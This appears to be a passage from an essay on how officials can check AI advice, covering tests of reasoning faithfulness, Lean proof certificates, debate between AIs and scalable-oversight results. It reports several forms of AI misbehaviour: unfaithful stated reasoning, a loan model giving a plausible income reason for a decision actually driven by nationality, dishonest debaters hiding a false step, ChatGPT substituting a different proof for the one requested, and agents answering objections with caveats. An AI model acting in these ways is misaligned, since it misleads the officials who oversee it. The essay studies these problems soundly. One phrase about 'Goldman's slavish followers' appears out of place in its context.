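Another method is to tamper with the model's reasoning and check whether its answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same when filler replaces all the reasoning, the model did not need the reasoning to reach it.

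Later findings are more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason this way, though the comparison used only one type of hint and one set of questions. It also describes work showing that a model can appear faithful and still leave out key factors. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. It also cites a 2026 finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

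Stated reasoning is therefore probably most trustworthy on hard problems that a model has to work through in writing. It deserves less trust on questions the model could have answered immediately, which may well include a request to endorse a policy. The 2025 figure also describes particular models, most of which have since been replaced, so an agency would have to take its own measurements on the model it uses.

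### Which kind of reason an official needs

Kim and colleagues distinguish between why an answer is correct and why the model gave it. Suppose an AI advises a health minister to close a rural hospital because another is only 15 minutes away by road. The minister can check this by having someone drive the route in January. If the claim is true, it is a reason to close the hospital, whatever led the AI to mention it.

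The AI may have given its advice because the minister sounded eager to save money. Its stated reason would then be true but unfaithful, since it was not what led to the advice. If the AI had faithfully reported that the wording of the question changed its answer, the minister would have a good reason to discount the advice but would learn nothing about hospitals. For a single decision, an official therefore mainly needs reasons that can be checked on their merits.

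But checking those reasons does not reveal what the AI left out. For example, the other hospital might have no maternity ward. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study often checked the parts of an answer that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The minister should also ask someone who wants to keep the hospital open for the best case against closing it.

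The actual cause of a decision matters more when the official cannot check the stated reasons, because the official can then only judge whether the system is trustworthy in cases like this one. The cause also matters when it would make the decision unlawful. A bank's model might refuse a loan because of the applicant's nationality but generate an explanation based on the applicant's income, which really is low. A loan officer who checked the income would find nothing wrong. A plausible reason written afterwards would also not be the explanation that the EU's Court of Justice requires.

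Asking the model is a poor way to find out the real cause of a decision. As in the hint test, the bank can instead change only the nationality on a thousand old applications and see how many decisions change.

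## Answers that can be checked without being understood

Some answers need no explanation because people can test them directly. Suppose a city asks an AI to plan its school bus routes. City staff don't need to know how the AI made the plan to check that every child gets picked up, no bus is overloaded and every ride takes less than 45 minutes.

Mathematics has the strongest examples. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades, and a computer program called Lean confirmed proofs that few people could follow. This allowed people to oversee the work without understanding the proofs. These theorems are more certain than most of what human mathematicians publish, because few published proofs go through such a strict check.

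### How a proof checker works

A proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow from axioms or from something already proved. Mathematicians leave out most of the small steps when they write for each other, and a referee decides whether the gaps are harmless. In Lean, a human or AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and software fills in the routine steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the completed proof against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

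A proof checker's kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. They do have to trust the kernel, but it is small enough for specialists to examine, and anyone who doubts it can run the proof through a second kernel written by someone else.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, gives an idea of how cheap such proofs have become. A model solved ten open problems for about $2,000 worth of computing at the company's public prices, then translated each argument into Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes what a reader of such a release should check. The keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap in a proof, and an added axiom could let the author assume the conclusion. OpenAI's main files contained neither, and anyone can repeat those checks by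 computer.

The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person who knows the subject must still confirm that this is the statement people meant. Lean gives no error message if it isn't. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. An author who overlooks this could prove a statement that is false for ordinary subtraction.

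Someone still has to read a proof's statement and definitions, though this is usually far less work than following the proof. Officials who check an AI's output against a rule must likewise examine the rule itself. A proof checker could have certified that Robodebt's software correctly divided each person's annual income by 26 fortnights, but the fault was in the instruction to divide it. A bus plan that keeps every ride under 45 minutes may still leave six-year-olds waiting beside a main road if nobody thought to forbid that.

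### The local smoothing proof

On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so they focus much less at a typical moment than at the worst one. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's statement, reports that the result settles two other famous problems in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room it takes to turn a needle, which people did not prove in three dimensions until 2025.

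The Lean version was ready the next day. When the kernel accepted it, quite possibly no human understood the proof. OpenAI published both versions a week later. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the new results mean.

A Lean certificate verifies the theorem but not necessarily the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². They asked for that argument in Lean. The chatbot instead returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which certified the theorem even though the written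 proof was still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's September paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with its Lean code. At one point the paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the code proves a weaker bound that needs five. At another point, the code proves a different inequality by a different method. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

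The mismatch is harmless to anyone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, because nobody has verified that step. Likewise, an official who receives a tested answer with an untested explanation should not trust the explanation just because the answer passed its test.

### A counterexample that anyone can test

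Following the Lean proof of local smoothing would take a specialist a long time. The answer to another old problem, the Jacobian conjecture, fits in three lines. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which take a point in space and return another. It says that if such a map never merges neighbouring points, it never merges distant points either, so that it can always be reversed. In July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable found a map in three dimensions for which this is false:

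F(x, y, z) = (A, B, C), where

- A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader can confirm by hand that the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy is −1/2 and 4 + 3xy is −1/2. A is then −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4, and B and C are zero. The remaining step is to show that the map never sends neighbouring points to the same point. This follows if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero, and a page of calculus shows that it is −2 everywhere.

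Finding the map was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of a map this size could have 1,329 varying terms. All of them must cancel, and that imposes far more conditions than there are coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to succeed.

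Independent checks in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) soon verified the map in Isabelle, a different proof checker. A fault in Lean would be unlikely to affect Isabelle too, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement among Goldman's slavish followers.

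People came to understand the map only afterwards, and still only partly. Tao rebuilt it from a simple operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different starting points lead to the same product. This explains why the map merges points. Another part of the construction works algebraically, but Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it, and people can know that the conjecture is false without one.

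### Why theorists wanted more than correct proofs

Mathematicians have mixed feelings about these results. Hindustan Times reports that many at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October complained that AI companies had flooded the field with papers almost nobody can read. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, said the companies were doing only one part of the job. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen complains that one of OpenAI's papers spends pages on routine setup and then introduces its central idea without comment. He writes that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

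The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, requires authors to show that they understand their papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding them, and such authors could not answer basic questions at a conference. Each paper for the 2027 meeting therefore needs a video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* says the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author, who may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

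That rule serves a purpose because STOC exists partly so that researchers can learn from each other. If the conference only certified theorems, the rule would be absurd, since a proof can be correct even if its author explains it badly. But the video is an imperfect test of whether others can learn from an author. Viewers can't interrupt a recording with questions, so an author could smoothly deliver a rehearsed explanation that an AI wrote without mastering the proof. Ten minutes of live questions would probably reveal more, though they would be hard to arrange for every submission.

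Understanding is useful mainly because people can apply it elsewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who grasped the ideas in a batch of 372 AI-generated papers could put those ideas to many new uses, some of them practical. A certificate gives them only one true statement, whereas Tao's account of the Jacobian map suggests where else to look, such as at products of other polynomials.

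Understanding a plan also helps when circumstances change. If the city's bus plan passes every test in August and a bridge closes in October, a planner who knows why the routes run as they do can see which one has room for a detour. A planner who only checked the plan has to go back to the AI and test its new answer from the start. That may be adequate, as long as the AI is available and there is time.

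Companies can supply both a checked proof and an explanation. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, according to OpenAI. The October release had a larger backlog, and people still take much longer to explain a proof than Lean takes to check it.

### Debate between AIs

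Without a proof checker, even physicists must rely on expert judgement. In October OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang-Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. The company did not publish the proof, and five physicists are deciding what to do with it. They have said they "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing it. Most questions that governments ask have no proof checker either, and many could not be settled by any small group of experts.

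In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs check each other by arguing for opposite answers while a less capable human judge decides who wins. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Suppose two AIs disagree about the total of 1,000 invoices. The judge asks each for the subtotal of the first 500 and of the last 500. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and splits it again. After ten rounds at most, the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge can read. The judge can then tell which AI lied without adding up the invoices, provided that the other AI knew the right figures.

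Akbir Khan and colleagues reported the best-known experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Each question was about a long story and had two possible answers. Two language models that could read the story each argued for one answer. The judge could not read the story, but saw their arguments and quotations that software had matched to the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. When weaker language models acted as judges, their accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive.

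The judges in that experiment lacked information but could have understood the story, whereas Altman's president lacks ability. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that judges who were missing a text did better with debate than when answering alone. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judges had all the information but were weaker than the debaters.

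In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues also found mixed results when they had AIs debate disputed claims about COVID-19 in front of judges with strong views. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% over advice from a single AI, but it helped judges with mainstream beliefs about three times as much as it helped sceptics. Judges who already lean one way may attend mostly to arguments that suit them, much as selective adherence would predict.

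*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimates how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage would score about ten points in eleven games. The estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game and less than 14% in three other games, including one about finding backdoors in code. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

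Debate also has a theoretical weakness. A dishonest AI can build an argument from hundreds of plausible steps, one of them false, and its opponent may be sure the conclusion is wrong without being able to find the false step. This cannot happen in the invoice example, because the honest AI knows every figure. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that avoids the problem in theory. Their proof assumes that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probability of each step, which might well be untrue of an argument for or against a war.

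### Judging research proposals

Debate needs a judge who can recognise the better argument, and an agency with too few human judges might want to use an AI. It is doubtful that an AI can do this when there is no score to consult. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this on AI safety research. They had a model write research proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals about which the researchers felt strongly. The best AI model agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%.

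Fable 5 had the best score, sixty per cent, or about 55 of the 92 pairs. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 25, and several models were tested, so luck may have contributed. A Claude Fable model had found the Jacobian counterexample in July, so skill at mathematics evidently does not guarantee this kind of judgement.

The labels are also weaker evidence than a Lean certificate. They record which proposal researchers preferred, but nobody carried out both projects to see which taught the field more. A model that disagreed with the researchers could be right, but an agency that wanted to rely on it would have no way to show that.

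Models do better when research has a measurable result. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that many recent evaluations have found that AI agents can make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people can delegate a task even to AIs they do not trust if success is measured by an easily verified number. People still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

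Without such a number, agents still struggle to judge their own work. *rTaste* (2026) had research agents read a new paper, propose five small experiments and choose one. It found no evidence that the experiment an agent chose was better than the one it had written first. In a test that AI as Normal Technology describes, agents spent up to six days on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' original authors reviewed and rejected both results. These reviewers knew that AI had written the work, which may have made them harsher. But the agents' own automated reviews had already raised many of the same objections, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So an AI may be useful to an official as a critic even when it cannot be trusted to choose the best option.

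### What makes an answer checkable

People seem able to check an answer they do not understand when five conditions hold. There has to be a clear standard of success, as there is for a theorem in Lean but not for a research proposal. Testing the answer must take much less work than finding it, as it did with the Jacobian map. Unless one test is conclusive, similar cases need to recur, because a single correct forecast could be luck. Feedback has to arrive in time to affect the next decision. Finally, whoever checks the answer should be unlikely to make the same errors as whoever produced it.

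A forecast of tax revenue, a benefits claim and a decision to go to war compare as follows:

| | Forecast of next year's fuel tax revenue | Benefits claim | Decision to go to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear standard | Yes, the money collected | Mostly, though some legal tests require judgement | No, people disagree about the aim |
| Cheap tests | Yes, on past years | Often, such as a call to an employer | Only for some factual claims |
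| Repeated cases | Yes, every month | Yes, thousands a year | Hardly any |
| Quick feedback | Within months | Only if the agency rechecks cases | Often years, and never for the option not taken |
| Independent checkers | Other forecasters | Employers and appeal bodies | Few, since advisers often share the same intelligence |

The tax forecast is the easiest to check. Suppose an AI's monthly forecasts beat the finance ministry's in 9 months out of 12. If the two were equally good, the AI would do at least that well about 7% of the time, so the ministry should probably wait for more results. If the AI wins 18 months out of 24, the figure falls to about 1%. The real evidence would be somewhat weaker, because one recession can spoil the forecasts for many months in a row. A minister could still rely on the forecast without following the model's reasoning. The minister could not use this method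 to check a claim that a tax cut had made the economy grow, because nobody can observe the same year without the cut.

Benefits claims are nearly as easy to check, but that doesn't help if nobody checks them, as happened in Michigan. Checking is harder where the law is vague. Whether someone earned $500 in a given week has a definite answer, but two honest caseworkers may disagree about whether a claimant made a reasonable effort to find work.

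AI advice about war is, in every respect, the hardest to check. ChinaTalk's *$25k Contest*, which invites proposals for testing AI advice to national leaders, observes that a president cannot judge from a model's excellent exam results whether to believe what it says about the survival of the Iranian regime. Existing tests mostly measure what models tend to recommend. One test, which uses 400 multiple-choice foreign policy scenarios, has found some models much more inclined to escalate than others. That is useful to know about an adviser, but a cautious model is not necessarily correct, and the scenarios have no recorded outcomes to check its answers against.

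A leader can have people check parts of an AI's advice. A recommendation to attack may depend on how many missiles the enemy has, the state of a road, or what a particular building is used for, and analysts can investigate each of these. If the case for war rests on 20 such claims and each is independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only about 36% (0.95²⁰), so checking them could expose a bad plan. Even if all 20 proved true, the leader would still have to judge how the enemy would respond and whether the aim was worth the deaths, and no test before the war could settle either question.
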